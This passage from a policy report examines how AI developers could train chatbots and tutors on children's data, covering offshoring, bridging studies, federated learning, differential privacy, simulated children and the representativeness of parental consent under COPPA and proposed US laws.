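The best-known datasets are evidence against this, since researchers made them in rich countries with well-developed privacy and research rules. MyST, the collection of science-tutor recordings that Attia and colleagues used, contains about 400 hours of speech from American pupils in grades three to five. Two older collections, CMU Kids and OGI Kids, also come from the United States, while PF-STAR comes from Britain, Germany, Italy and Sweden. One of the main sets of classroom transcripts covers 1,660 mathematics lessons in four American school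 districts. The researchers presumably chose these countries because they lived there and wanted to study local children.

Datasets from elsewhere often have a local purpose too. Speechocean762 contains 5,000 English sentences spoken by 250 Chinese learners, half of them children. Its makers designed it for software that scores learners' pronunciation, so recordings of British children would not have served that purpose. An American company has also acquired children's speech technology from a strict jurisdiction, when the education publisher Curriculum Associates bought SoapBox Labs in 2023. SoapBox, based in Dublin, had built its speech recogniser for children while subject to the GDPR.

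These examples are biased toward research, because researchers publish their datasets and describe how they made them, while companies usually don't. Datatang, a Chinese data vendor, advertises recordings of children in several languages, including American English. Such a listing may include the number of speakers and hours, but outsiders can seldom learn who bought the recordings or why the vendor made them where it did. Offshoring may be undocumented because it is rare or because it is well hidden.

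The closest case involves adults. Worldcoin, an identity project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scanned people's irises in Kenya, Indonesia and other countries in exchange for a cryptocurrency, and used some of the scans to train its software. Kenya suspended the project in 2023, and in 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the data it had collected there. Uncertainty about American financial law, rather than privacy law, kept Worldcoin from offering the currency in the United States. The project also scanned people in Europe, where privacy law is strict.

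Meta left minors' accounts out of its training data in Australia as well as in Europe, which is evidence against the prediction that strict rules move data collection to other countries. A large company may find it simpler to apply one cautious rule in most of the world than a different rule in each country. That would protect more children than any single law requires, but it would remove data from children whose languages are already scarce in training sets.

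Companies already send adult annotation abroad without pressure from privacy law, as OpenAI's reliance on Filipino and Bangladeshi annotators suggests. If developers start paying children to judge answers or record speech, they could hire in the same countries because wages are lower, even if American and European law allowed the work at home.

### How the mix can change without anyone moving

A chatbot company with users in a hundred countries already receives their conversations, so it can change whose data it uses just by deleting some of it. In contrast, a drug company that wants foreign patients for a clinical trial must find foreign hospitals to run it.

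Suppose a company has 1,000 conversations with teenagers in its training data, 300 of them with Americans, and a new law bars it from using only the American ones. As in the earlier example, the company recognises three-quarters of the American teenagers, so it removes 225 conversations and keeps 75. The American share of the teenage data falls from 30% to just under 10%, even though the company has not opened a foreign office or collected data from any more children. A strict national law seems more likely to shift the data in this way than to make companies deliberately seek out children abroad. The shift depends on the company applying the law country by country, which Meta mostly did not do.

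### Would foreign children's data fit other children?

The model would then learn about teenagers mostly from young people outside the United States. This would hardly matter for some purposes. For example, nine-year-olds in Nairobi and Chicago both tend to have trouble following very long sentences. But it could matter a great deal for others, such as teaching fractions. English speakers name the top number first, as in "one third". Korean, Chinese and Japanese speakers name the bottom number first, roughly "of three parts, one", which describes what a fraction is. In 1999 Miura and colleagues reported that, before any lessons on fractions, Korean children matched them to pictures better than American and Croatian children did. Later work by Paik and Mix questioned that comparison, but an AI tutor trained on Korean children's mistakes could still easily misjudge which step an American child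 will find confusing.

Children of the same age have also had different amounts of schooling in different countries. A nine-year-old in England has usually been at school for about five years, and one in Finland for about two. A model trained on data from English children might overestimate how well a Finnish nine-year-old reads, and giving the model the child's exact age would not reduce the error.

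Advice about family and distress probably transfers worst between countries. Whether a child should tell a teacher about violence at home depends on what the teacher must do next, which varies by country. Children also differ in whether they describe unhappiness as a feeling, a stomach ache or trouble at school. A model trained to notice signs of unhappiness in one country may miss them in another, and mistakes do the most damage in these conversations.

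Data from another country could mislead a developer. In the sky example, American children chose the detailed answer 30% of the time. Suppose the developer can use only data from children in another country, who choose it 60% of the time, perhaps because their teachers expect long answers. A model that gives every child the answer these children prefer will give American children the detailed one, although 70% of them would choose the short one. The American children are then no better off than with a model trained only on adults. The developer could still truthfully advertise the model as trained on children's judgements, and parents would naturally assume that it suited their children.

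*Industry-sponsored clinical research outside high-income countries* (Murthy, Mandl and Bourgeois, 2015) raises the same concern about drug trials, noting that participants recruited outside rich countries may not represent the people who will eventually take the drugs.

### Bridging studies for AI

Under ICH E5, a 1998 international guideline, a drug company can use foreign trials to support an application to regulators if it shows that the results apply to the new population. When there is doubt, the company runs a bridging study, a smaller trial in the new region that tests whether the foreign results hold there. *Foreign Clinical Trials Under Scrutiny*, in Applied Clinical Trials, quotes an FDA official's view that the company bears the burden of proof. Relevant differences between populations include underlying illnesses, other treatments, diet and herbal remedies.

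The guideline separates differences in people themselves, such as genes and body size, from differences in their surroundings, such as medical practice and culture. A company first assesses how sensitive its drug is to both kinds. If a bridging study finds the same response at the same dose, the company can use the foreign results. If people respond similarly at a different dose, the company may be able to keep the foreign results and change the dose. If the response is different altogether, the company may have to run full trials.

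A developer could follow the same steps. Suppose it trains a tutor on Kenyan children's conversations, and 70% of Kenyan children answer a key question correctly after using it, compared with 60% of those who use the version without that training. If the developer wants to sell the tutor in Ohio, it could randomly give children there one version or the other and set them the same quiz. By the earlier calculation, it would need about 360 children in each group to detect a gain of that size. If the gain appears, the developer has good reason to use the Kenyan data. If it doesn't, the developer could try the equivalent of a new dose, perhaps by changing the examples and wording to match an Ohio textbook, and test again. If that fails too, it needs data from children in Ohio.

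Like the supervised studies described earlier, this one would expose far less data than a company's chat logs. Showing that the gain in Ohio was as large as the gain in Kenya would take several times as many children as this study would include. The study would also have to be repeated for different uses, because a model that explains fractions well in both places could still fail to recognise distress in one of them.

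No law on chatbots requires anything like this. The EU's AI Act comes closest. It requires training and testing data for high-risk systems, which include some used to assess pupils, to reflect the geographical and behavioural setting in which people will use the system. An ordinary chatbot that a child uses for homework would generally not count as high-risk.

### Who bears the risk and who benefits

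Duke's researchers asked whether trials in poorer countries met the health needs of the people there, and whether the children would be able to get the treatment afterwards. The answer can be yes. Riska, in *Globalisering av klinisk forskning*, reports that the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel thought Glickman and colleagues were too negative about foreign trials. His example was a trial in Costa Rica of a vaccine against the virus that causes cervical cancer. The cancer was common there, so people in the country that took the risk had a lot to gain.

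In *Globalization of pediatric research*, Arienti, Pansieri and colleagues (2019) looked at 322 drug trials that involved only children in Latin America between 2000 and 2015, and found a large gap between the research and what children there needed. Poverty can also make a country more attractive to trial sponsors. Porter describes an Indian government working group that criticised low spending on public health but also presented the many untreated patients as a selling point. Duke's researchers worried that a trial might be some families' only access to a doctor, which makes it hard to refuse. A school with few books could face a milder version of this pressure if it were offered a free tablet or a year of tutoring software in exchange for pupils' data.

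Unlike a drug, which works no better in the country where it was tested, an AI model tends to work better for the children whose data it learned from. If the company offers the model in their language at a price they can afford, those children may be better served than children in the rich country. Giving them access to a model also costs far less than supplying a drug. The arrangement is unfair when a company records children in one country and sells the product only in another. The recorded children then get nothing in return for bearing the risk of a leak, and the experience of the families in Kano suggests they would have little prospect of a remedy.

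India's old drug rules suggest a way to keep companies from moving data collection abroad to avoid strict rules. After 2005, India still generally barred foreign companies from bringing the first and riskiest stage of human testing there, and it allowed later stages only alongside trials in other countries. The rules were meant to protect Indians from risks that other countries would not accept for their own people. A similar rule for AI would let a company train on children's conversations abroad only if it did the same at home, under the same safeguards. This would remove the incentive to go abroad for looser rules, but it would also block some useful projects. For example, a US company building a reading tutor trained on Hausa-speaking children in Kano would have difficulty finding similar children at home. A sensible version of the rule would therefore exempt products made for the children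 who supply the data.

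## Can models learn from children without exposing their data?

A company that builds a tutor from children's conversations doesn't have to copy those conversations to its own servers and let engineers read them. It could train the model on the children's own devices, add random noise so that no single child affects the result much, or use simulated children instead. Each method reduces exposure but also loses some of what makes children's data useful.

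Removing names protects children less than people expect. Suppose a child writes that her twin plays for the under-12 team and their father has just lost his job at the paper mill. The message contains no name, but many people in her town could identify her. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (Addae, Rogachova and colleagues, 2026) recommends filtering out such details and keeping children's conversations out of training unless a parent agrees. The paper acknowledges that some personal details may still get past the filters and into later versions of a model.

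### Training on the child's own device

In federated learning, the data stays where it is and the model travels. The European Union's *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025) sets out how a round of training works. For a maths tutor on 10,000 children's tablets, it would go like this:

1. The company's server sends the current model to every tablet.
2. Each tablet trains its copy on that child's conversations, which slightly changes the numbers that make up the model.
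3. The tablet sends those changes, called an update, back to the server. The conversations stay on the tablet.
4. The server combines the updates into one new model and sends it out for the next round.

The company repeats this until the model is good enough.

An update can still reveal a conversation, because the tablet calculates the update from the conversation. Suppose a very small model takes two inputs, the number of hints a child has used and the minutes spent so far, and predicts whether the child will get the next question right. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant. In a standard training step on one example, the constant changes by some amount, and each weight changes by that amount times its input. If a child has used 3 hints in 12 minutes and the constant changes by 0.02, the weights change by 0.06 and 0.24. Anyone who sees the update can divide the weight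 changes by 0.02 and recover the 3 and the 12 exactly.

A language model's update combines the effects of many words, so it is harder to recover a message from it. But Addae and colleagues list reconstructing training data from updates among the attacks that makers of children's apps should guard against. Companies can encrypt the updates so that the server can read only their total, not any one child's update. The finished model can still memorise what a child wrote.

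The best results with children's data come from hospitals. *An international study presenting a federated learning AI platform* (2024) describes a program that classifies and outlines children's brain tumours, trained across 19 sites without pooling the scans. Compared with training on pooled scans, performance fell by less than 1.5% in classification and 3% in outlining. Federated training also improved outlining by 20 to 30% at three hospitals outside the network, presumably compared with training at a single site. For a rare disease, the small loss in performance is well worth accepting to avoid pooling scans, though *The Expanding Frontier*, a review of AI in children's brain imaging, describes real-world use as limited.

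In *Unlocking Multi-Site Clinical Data* (2026), an autism study, clinics reduce videos of children to moving skeletons before training, so even the data that stays in the clinic doesn't show faces. The skeletons keep the movements, which are all the program needs. Conversations can't be simplified this way, because the details that could identify a child are often the ones that explain the problem.

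A hospital also has many patients, checked diagnoses and staff to run the training, while a child's tablet holds a few unlabelled conversations. *Federated Anomaly Detection for Early-Stage Diagnosis of Autism Spectrum Disorders* (2024) is closer to a chatbot company's situation because it proposes screening children through a game on their own devices.

For speech, the nearest evidence comes from older people and people with dysarthria, a condition that makes speech hard to understand. In *Regularized Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Dysarthric and Elderly Speech Recognition*, Zhong, Geng and colleagues (2025) explain that keeping recordings apart makes it even harder to learn from a small number of very different speakers. Their improvements to the standard federated method removed at most about 2% of its errors. Young children's speech is also scarce and varied, so it would probably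 raise the same difficulty, but there seems to be no published federated study of it.

The largest chatbots are too big to train on a tablet. A company could instead train a smaller model there, such as a reward model that learns from children's choices between answers. If the company used the device's age signal to include only children's tablets, the model's scores would reflect children's preferences without the company seeing any child's choices. But its engineers couldn't read the conversations to check those choices, so they might never discover that a father had borrowed the tablet or that a class had agreed to always pick the silliest answer.

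### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a result, whatever method they use. Imagine training a model twice, once with a particular child's record and once without it. Because the training includes random noise, each run could produce many different models. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, give the standard definition. A training process M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

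P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

The number ε, called the privacy budget, limits how much one record can change the chance of any result. At ε = 0.1, the record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely. At ε = 2 the limit is about 7.4 times, and at ε = 8 it is almost 3,000 times, although real attacks usually achieve far less than the limit allows. The number δ is a small allowance for exceeding this limit, which developers usually set below one divided by the number of records.

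The simplest use is to publish a single figure. Suppose a company asks n children which answer about the sky they prefer, and wants to publish the share who choose the detailed one. One child can change that share by at most 1/n. The company can therefore protect each child by adding noise from the Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak, with a standard deviation of

√2 / (εn)

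At ε = 0.1, the standard deviation of the noise is 1.4 percentage points for 1,000 children and 71 points for 20. If the true share is 30%, a company with data on 1,000 children will usually publish a figure between 27% and 33%. With data on only 20 children, adding one standard deviation of noise would turn 30% into 101%.

Privacy noise makes small samples much less reliable than they already are. Sampling error is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of people sampled, while privacy noise is proportional to 1/n, so it grows faster as the sample gets smaller. The two are about equal for 1,000 children. For 20 children, the sampling error is about 0.10 and the privacy noise is seven times as large. With a dataset of 1,000 adults and 20 children, the company could describe the adults' preferences well but say almost nothing about the children's.

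A looser privacy budget would make this figure usable, since at ε = 2 the noise for 20 children falls to 0.035. But a language model has to learn far more than one number, and everything it learns from the children's data uses up some of the budget.

### How private training treats unusual people

To train a model this way, developers draw a random batch of records and calculate a gradient for each, which describes how the model should change to do better on that record. They shrink any gradient longer than a set limit so that no single record can change the model too much. They then add up the gradients, add random noise in proportion to the limit, and adjust the model. Developers track the total privacy loss across these steps and must stop training when it reaches the privacy budget.

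Clipping reduces the influence of the records that the model has most to learn from. Suppose a batch contains 950 messages from adults and 50 from children, and gradient length is capped at 1. The model already predicts the adults' messages fairly well, so their gradients have a length of 0.8 and are unchanged. The children's gradients have a length of 4, and clipping cuts them to 1. If the gradients within each group all point the same way, the children provide 21% of the total push on the model before clipping (200 out of 960) and 6% afterwards (50 out of 810). The noise then obscures the children's small total more than the adults' large one.

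Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) were the first to show this unequal loss of accuracy, in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. They trained a model with differential privacy to classify gender from photographs. It was much less accurate on black faces than on white ones, and the gap was wider than when the same model was trained without privacy protection.

Later studies reviewed by Demelius and colleagues found the effect even with loose privacy budgets and small imbalances between groups. A group with more complex records can be harmed even when it makes up most of the data, so adding more children's records to a dataset might not be enough to prevent the harm. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, tracing the harm to the groups' sizes, differences in their data, and clipping.

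Researchers disagree about how far better training can fix this. A 2023 study suggested that the problem mostly disappears if developers choose settings specifically for private training instead of reusing those that suit ordinary training. Demelius and colleagues tested this idea on personal records and images, and found that it often improved the balance between accuracy and fairness but didn't reliably remove the gap. Trying many settings on the same people's data also reveals a little more about them. *SoftAdaClip* (2025) replaces the hard limit on gradients with a smooth one that adapts during training, and reports smaller gaps between groups under the same formal privacy guarantee.

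Small groups do not all suffer equally. *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026) tested private image generators and found that the loss of quality varied substantially between demographic groups. Experiments of this kind mostly compare people by characteristics such as sex or race. It is reasonable to infer from how clipping works that children would lose more than adults, but how much more is unknown.

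Children may also need the protection more. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found that the smallest groups in a dataset were the most exposed to membership inference, an attack that works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) reduced differences in risk between groups by giving each group its own clipping limit. Using this remedy for children also requires knowing their ages.

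### Language models trained with differential privacy

*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) describes Google's VaultGemma, released in 2025, as the only public large language model whose developers used private training throughout pretraining. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's researchers tested about a million samples of the model's training data and detected no memorisation, whereas they detected some in every version of Gemma trained without privacy protection.

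This protection made VaultGemma much weaker. It performs about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. On a trivia test, it scored 11%, against 40% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. The ordinary model also had a newer design and training recipe, which may explain some of its advantage.

Google limited the damage by using about 518,000 passages in each training step, so the noise was small compared with the total. A company with a few thousand children's conversations couldn't do this. Differential privacy works best on very large datasets, so a company that adopted it would have a reason to gather more children's data.

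VaultGemma's guarantee of ε = 2 applies to each passage of 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 750 words, not to each person. For someone who wrote 50 such passages, it weakens to about ε = 100, which is too weak to offer meaningful protection. Parents would want a guarantee that covers everything their child typed. Developers can provide this by clipping each child's total contribution instead of each passage's. Federated learning makes this fairly easy because every tablet sends a single update per round.

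A company is more likely to pretrain a model normally and use differential privacy only when fine-tuning it on children's conversations. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on an older model, GPT-J, using Wikipedia articles written after its original training. The researchers had the model write about subjects in AI and checked its claims against the articles. When it was fine-tuned without privacy protection, 37.7% of its claims were correct on average. With differential privacy at ε = 8, 31.6% were correct, slightly lower than the 32.9% for the original model, which had not been trained on the articles.

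In further tests, a fact had to recur several times in the data before a privately trained model learned it. Under stricter privacy budgets, the model failed to learn even facts that appeared much more often. It also tended to invent something false instead of leaving the fact out.

Differential privacy suppresses rare patterns whether or not they are sensitive, which is a serious problem for a tutor. If three children in 10,000 share an odd misunderstanding of fractions and three others mention a parent's illness, the method suppresses both, because its effect depends on how many children's records contain a pattern. It is better suited to learning common patterns, such as most children's preference for a shorter answer about the sky. Private fine-tuning also did no significant harm to what GPT-J already knew, so a company could try it without ruining the model.

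Less memorisation doesn't make a model fairer either. Tenorio and colleagues found that VaultGemma favoured stereotyped sentences less than ordinary Gemma models did, but it wasn't reliably less biased when it wrote text or answered questions.

### Simulated children

Synthetic data avoids exposing children's data if it is made without real children's conversations. Adults can write messages as they imagine a child would, or describe a child to a model and have it play the part. *LLM Safety for Children* (2025) tested six models for harmful answers using 560 simulated users, both children and adults. The simulated children had personalities and interests drawn from research on real children. Simulation suits this kind of test because it would be wrong to ask real children to draw out harmful content.

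How accurate the imitation is depends on what one measures. *Benchmarking LLMs for Mimicking Child-Caregiver Language in Interaction* (2024) compared models with CHILDES, a large collection of transcripts of children talking with adults. When GPT-4o and Llama 3 wrote a single reply as a child, their sentences grew longer and more complex with the age they were imitating, much as real children's do. The models differed more from real children when they kept up a conversation over several turns.

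*Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (Bunzeck and Padovani, 2026) examined whole conversations that GPT-4 had written between adults and children aged 2, 5, 10 and 15. The vocabulary was realistic, but the sentences weren't. In the table, a fragment is an utterance without a full predicate, such as "the red one", and a complex utterance has at least two full predicates.

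| Conversations | Fragments | Complex utterances |
|---|---|---|
| Real, with children over 3 | 39% | 14% |
| Written by GPT-4, with a 5-year-old | 5% | 66% |
| Written by GPT-4, with a 10-year-old | 2% | 75% |
| Written by a small model fine-tuned on real transcripts | 39% | 9% |

The children GPT-4 simulated also made too few grammatical mistakes, and each speaker followed the other's meaning too closely. A tutoring model trained on such conversations would have many examples of children who explain their confusion in full sentences, but very few of children who type "wait what" and then change the subject.

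The comparison is weaker for teenagers, because Bunzeck and Padovani had to compare GPT-4's 15-year-olds with adults talking to each other. It also covers speech, and children may type to a chatbot differently from how they talk. The last row of the table comes from a pilot with 250 short conversations, and the researchers haven't yet checked whether these make sense or suit the child's age. Still, a small model did much better than GPT-4 on this measure after training on about 5% of the available transcripts.

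Work on simulated pupils shows similar weaknesses. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites interviews in which teachers who had tutored such pupils said the simulations systematically failed to seem authentic. It also cites a study that made simulated students more accurate by basing them on real students' learning records. The best ways to improve the imitation therefore need data from real learners, though perhaps not much of it.

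Fine-tuning a model on children's real transcripts brings back the risk of exposure, since the model may repeat parts of them. A developer could reduce this risk with differential privacy, but that would again disadvantage small groups. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) found that modelling each group separately usually produced fairer synthetic data. Under strong privacy protection, however, this approach produced less useful data and put the minority group at a disadvantage.

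Even a convincing simulation of children has to be checked against real ones. Suppose 30% of nine-year-olds add fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms, so that 1/2 + 1/3 becomes 2/5, but only 10% of simulated children do. A tutor that never corrects this mistake will fail three times as many real children as its tests predict, and running more simulations won't reveal the difference. A company could estimate the true share to within about five percentage points by giving the problem to 320 children.

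### Small panels and secure repositories

A company that needs data from only a few hundred children may not need any of this mathematics. It could run a supervised study like the one suggested earlier, in which perhaps 300 children compare answers on prepared topics. Staff would read what the children wrote, so the protection would come from collecting little, choosing harmless topics, letting few people see the results and deleting them on a fixed date.

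A panel's main weakness is that it misses rare events. If one child in 1,000 hints at abuse in a way the model fails to notice, a panel of 300 has only about a one in four chance of including such a child. Children who know a researcher will read their messages are also less likely to mention abuse. Panels are therefore a poor way to learn how children disclose distress, though they can show whether children understand an explanation.

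Secure repositories can hold more sensitive material. CHILDES and ClassBank, a collection of classroom recordings, already let researchers reuse conversations that others collected, so fewer families have to take part in new studies. With stricter repositories, researchers never receive the data. In OpenSAFELY, a British system for studying patients' health records, researchers write programs that run where the records are stored, and staff check the results before releasing them.

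A similar repository could hold conversations that children and parents had agreed to share. A developer would submit a model, and the repository would run it on the conversations and release only its scores. This would suit testing better than training. Staff can easily check a table of scores for private information, but not the billions of numbers in a trained model, any of which might help to reproduce a child's message. The developer would also have to trust the repository with a valuable model, because running it on the developer's own servers would expose the conversations.

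### What credit the law gives

European law still applies to these methods, though regulators consider protective steps. Hogan Lovells' *AI and federated learning*, a law firm's guide, says that training on local data must meet the GDPR's standards, and that whether updates count as anonymous depends on the case. The European Union's guide also warns against assuming that updates or finished models are anonymous. Still, a company that trained its model locally on tablets with a strict privacy budget would have a much better argument than one that copied every conversation.

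COPPA may be less restrictive. It covers the collection of children's information online, so it probably doesn't apply to a conversation that never leaves the tablet. It is less clear whether it covers the model update, especially if the update arrives with a device identifier, which the law treats as personal information.

S. 4199's ban on processing known minors' data for training has no exception for methods that protect privacy. It applies wherever the training happens and however much noise the company adds. A company might argue that the child's tablet does the processing, but it would have written the program and would receive the result. A 2025 California bill, which the governor vetoed, was clearer on this point. According to the California Senate's *AB 1064*, it would have barred developers from processing a child's information for training and from "enabling the processing" of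 it, which would probably have covered software on a tablet.

California's SB 1119 doesn't mention these methods either. It excludes data that no longer identifies anyone, which could cover a noisy statistic about 1,000 children. But the company would have to use the children's conversations to calculate the statistic, and the law restricts that use too.

S. 4199 regulates the purpose of training, not how much data the training exposes. A company could therefore train on a teenager's messages about self-harm without adding any noise, because the purpose is safety, but it couldn't train a fractions tutor on the same teenager's tablet, even at ε = 0.1.

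Supporters of a ban can reasonably reply that differential privacy can hide what one child said but doesn't stop a company from learning what keeps children in general talking, such as the warmer style most of them prefer. A simple ban is also easier to enforce, because parents have no practical way to check a company's claim about its privacy budget, or whether that budget covers all of a child's data or only single passages.

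Lawmakers could instead require a guarantee that covers each child's whole contribution, both for safety training and for any educational training the law allows. An outside auditor would have to inspect the training code and the privacy account, because nobody can confirm the guarantee by talking to the finished chatbot. Without such a provision, the restrictions favour simulated children, which a company can create without any minor's data and use for any purpose. The restrictions also make it harder for the company to check whether real children behave the same way.

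## Can consent make the data legitimate and representative?

A company that wants real children's conversations could ask families for them. A parent's agreement might make the use of the data fair to the child. But a model trained on that data will fit children in general only if the families who agree resemble those who don't.

### What a parent may agree to

Parents often make lasting decisions for their children, and most people expect them to do so for the child's good. Letting a company train on a child's conversations is different because most of the benefit goes to the company and later users, and nobody can reliably remove the data's influence afterwards.

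Medical researchers face a similar question when they take blood from healthy children to learn what is normal. In 1970 the theologian Paul Ramsey argued that no parent may volunteer a child for research that doesn't aim to help that child. Another theologian, Richard McCormick, replied in 1974 that a parent may do so if the risk is trivial, because everyone ought to accept small burdens for others. The US federal rules on research with children, adopted in 1983, are closer to McCormick's view.

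Under those rules, an ethics board must approve the study. If the study offers the child no direct benefit, its risks must normally be minimal, meaning no greater than those of daily life or a routine check-up. The board can allow slightly more risk if the study is likely to produce vital knowledge about a condition the child has, but then both parents usually have to agree. Anything riskier needs federal approval.

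If the board thinks the children can give assent, researchers must also seek it. A child who merely fails to object has not assented.

Courts can be stricter. In 2001 Maryland's highest court considered a Baltimore study that tested cheap ways of reducing lead paint hazards in rented homes and measured the lead in resident children's blood. The court wrote that parents can't consent to such research if it carries any risk to the child's health, then clarified that it meant more than minimal risk.

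The federal rules mainly cover research that the government funds or regulates, so they usually don't apply to a company training its own chatbot. For children under 13, the company still needs the verifiable parental consent that COPPA requires, which differs from research permission in several ways.

| | Study under the federal research rules | Training under COPPA consent |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on risk | The board must reject a study that is too risky, even if parents would agree | No general limit on the risk a parent can accept |
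| Outside review | Before the study starts | None required |
| Parent | Gives permission, unless the board waives it | Gives consent, and the company must take reasonable steps to check that the person is the parent |
| Child | Must usually assent if able to | Has no say |
| Leaving | At any time, without penalty | The parent can refuse further use, but the company may end the child's access |

COPPA is stricter than research practice about verifying who gives consent, since researchers seldom check who signed a form. But it leaves parents to judge the risk alone, from a notice the company wrote. A parent's permission means little if they don't understand the choice, as the Kano trial showed.

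An ethics board would probably see little risk in a child's questions about fractions once the company had removed identifying details. It would be much more cautious about a message describing a father's violence, and might ask whether the company could learn the same thing from adults or from a secure repository. It might also ask who would benefit, since a published study of how children disclose abuse could help every developer, while a private improvement to one chatbot mainly helps its owner.

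### When a parent is the wrong person to ask

Suppose a 15-year-old asks a chatbot whether she might be gay, or whether what her stepfather does to her is normal. Asking her parents for permission to train on that conversation may reveal to them that it took place. A general request at sign-up avoids this, but the parents then agree without knowing what the conversations will contain. An abusive parent could also refuse, withholding conversations that would help a model recognise abuse.

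The research rules partly deal with this problem. They let a board waive parental permission where requiring it would not reasonably protect the children, for example when they are neglected or abused. The researchers must then protect the children in some other way, perhaps by appointing an independent adult to look after their interests. A company's consent screen has no equivalent waiver or safeguard.

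Teenagers can often weigh such choices themselves. *Sources of potential bias*, a study of linking children's survey answers to official records, describes interviews in which people aged 17 to 19 considered both how sensitive their data was and what good the research might do. In 1982 Weithorn and Campbell found that 14-year-olds reasoned about hypothetical medical treatments roughly as well as adults. But a teenager who is upset and halfway through a conversation would struggle to decide calmly about training data.

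### Asking again at 18

Under US research guidance, investigators who still use identifiable data from people enrolled as children must generally seek their consent when they become adults, unless a review board waives the requirement. The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased, and its preamble specifically mentions those who consented as children without fully understanding the risks.

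A company could do the same with stored conversations, but not with a model it had already trained. It would also have to keep the conversations and the person's contact details, possibly for ten years or more, which conflicts with rules requiring early deletion. For most commercial training, deleting the conversations on time probably protects the child better than asking again.

Young adults could instead donate conversations they had as teenagers. An 18-year-old who had saved old chats about an eating disorder could read them, remove anything too private and decide whether to share the rest with researchers. Because the donor would be an adult, researchers would not need a parent's consent, and the ban in S. 4199 would probably not apply. The donors would still be a self-selected group, and the method would work badly for younger children, because conversations from age nine could not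 be donated until nine years later.

### Which families say yes

The best evidence on who consents comes from research in schools. With active consent, a child takes part only if a parent says yes, usually by signing a form. With passive consent, a child takes part unless a parent says no.

Far more children take part under passive consent than under active consent. Villarreal, Castro-Villarreal and Peterson pooled results from 38 American studies of mental health screening in schools. In the first round of screening, 55% of pupils took part under active consent and 90% under passive consent.

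Schools that choose different consent methods may differ in other ways too, so a randomised comparison is more convincing. The review *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* describes one in which researchers randomly assigned 1,129 mothers to opt-in or opt-out consent for linking data on their children's vaccinations and hospital visits. Only 21% of mothers in the opt-in group agreed to take part, while 95.6% of those in the opt-out group stayed in.

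Most parents who don't reply probably have no strong objection. They may have lost the form or never read it. But passive consent counts silence as agreement, so some of the parents who appear to agree never saw the letter.

The children missing from the data are often those researchers most want to reach. *Passive versus active parental permission* (Chartier, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2008) examined a depression screening programme in an American school district that switched from passive to active permission. Participation fell from 85% to 66% of eligible children, and fell more in groups at higher risk of depression.

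*The Effects of Requiring Parental Consent for Research on Adolescents' Risk Behaviors* (Liu, Cox and colleagues, 2017) combined 15 studies with 104,074 children. Participants recruited by active consent were younger, more likely to be girls and less likely to be African American, and they reported less substance use.

A Dutch study, *The Change From Passive to Active Parental Consent on Sample Composition* (Koning and van der Rijst, 2026), is partial evidence against this pattern. It examined adolescents in an alcohol-prevention project whose school moved to active consent because of the GDPR. Of the 691 who could have continued, 50.9% did. Those who dropped out were older and more often girls. They also drank more on average, but drinking did not predict who dropped out in the fuller statistical analysis, and the researchers concluded that the missing pupils were not a typical high-risk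 group. The study could not separate parents who withheld consent from pupils aged 16 and over who refused for themselves, and these pupils' refusals may explain why the dropouts were older.

Active consent produced samples with more girls in the American-led review and fewer in the Dutch school. A company therefore has to measure which children its consent process leaves out, rather than assume it knows.

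### How much consent can distort the data

The size of the distortion depends on how many families agree and how much they differ from the rest:

consenters' average − everyone's average = (1 − consent rate) × (consenters' average − non-consenters' average)

If a share c of families consent, and the averages are A for consenters and B for the others, the overall average is cA + (1 − c)B. The consenters' average minus the overall average is therefore (1 − c)(A − B).

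Suppose 30% of families let a company train on their children's conversations. Of those children, 20% raise distress with the chatbot at some point, compared with 40% of the rest. The company's data shows that 20% of children raise distress, but the true figure is

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 40% = 34%

The formula gives the same error of 14 percentage points, since 0.7 × (20 − 40) = −14. Recruiting more families won't reduce the error if the same kinds of family keep agreeing, so the company would still find 20% even with data from a million children.

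In this example, about 18% of the children who mention distress have parents who consent, compared with 36% of the other children. Training data collected this way would include too few children who mention distress, and a test based on the same data would understate how often the model has to respond to it.

Strugnell, Orellana and colleagues (2018), in *Active (Opt-In) Consent Underestimates Mean BMI-z and the Prevalence of Overweight*, measured Australian primary school pupils in two consecutive years, using active consent in the first and passive consent in the second. Participation rose from 36.3% to 86.4%. The first sample understated the share of children who were overweight or obese by 5.4 percentage points, and the error was significant only for girls. If the second sample represents all children, the formula implies that the rate was about 8.5 points higher among children whose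 parents didn't opt in.

A higher consent rate doesn't guarantee a smaller error. In the Australian study, active consent kept a much larger share of boys outside the big cities than of city boys, but the error in obesity rates was larger for the boys outside the cities. The error depends on whether the missing children differ from those who took part, and a company usually can't tell this from the data it has.

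Low consent also leaves fewer examples of rare problems, such as suicidal thoughts, even when the families who agree are typical.

Consent rules therefore select a subset of children. A chatbot trained only on the conversations of consenting families might fit the children of attentive, trusting parents quite well, but fit children with troubled home lives worse.

### Friction under COPPA

Parents often have to do more than sign a form to consent under COPPA. Approved methods include using a payment card, answering questions a child couldn't answer, and matching the parent's face to a photo ID. Each method may deter some willing parents, and families without a card or an up-to-date ID may find it hardest to consent.

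The 11% figure that comes up in this debate is from PRIVO's *COPPA Rule Review* (2024), a letter to regulators from a company that manages parental consent. PRIVO wrote that when it offers the card method, parents use it "up to 11% of the time" if they know the charge will be refunded. This is the maximum for the card method alone, not the share of parents who consented, because others may have used one of the other methods. PRIVO doesn't give the total.

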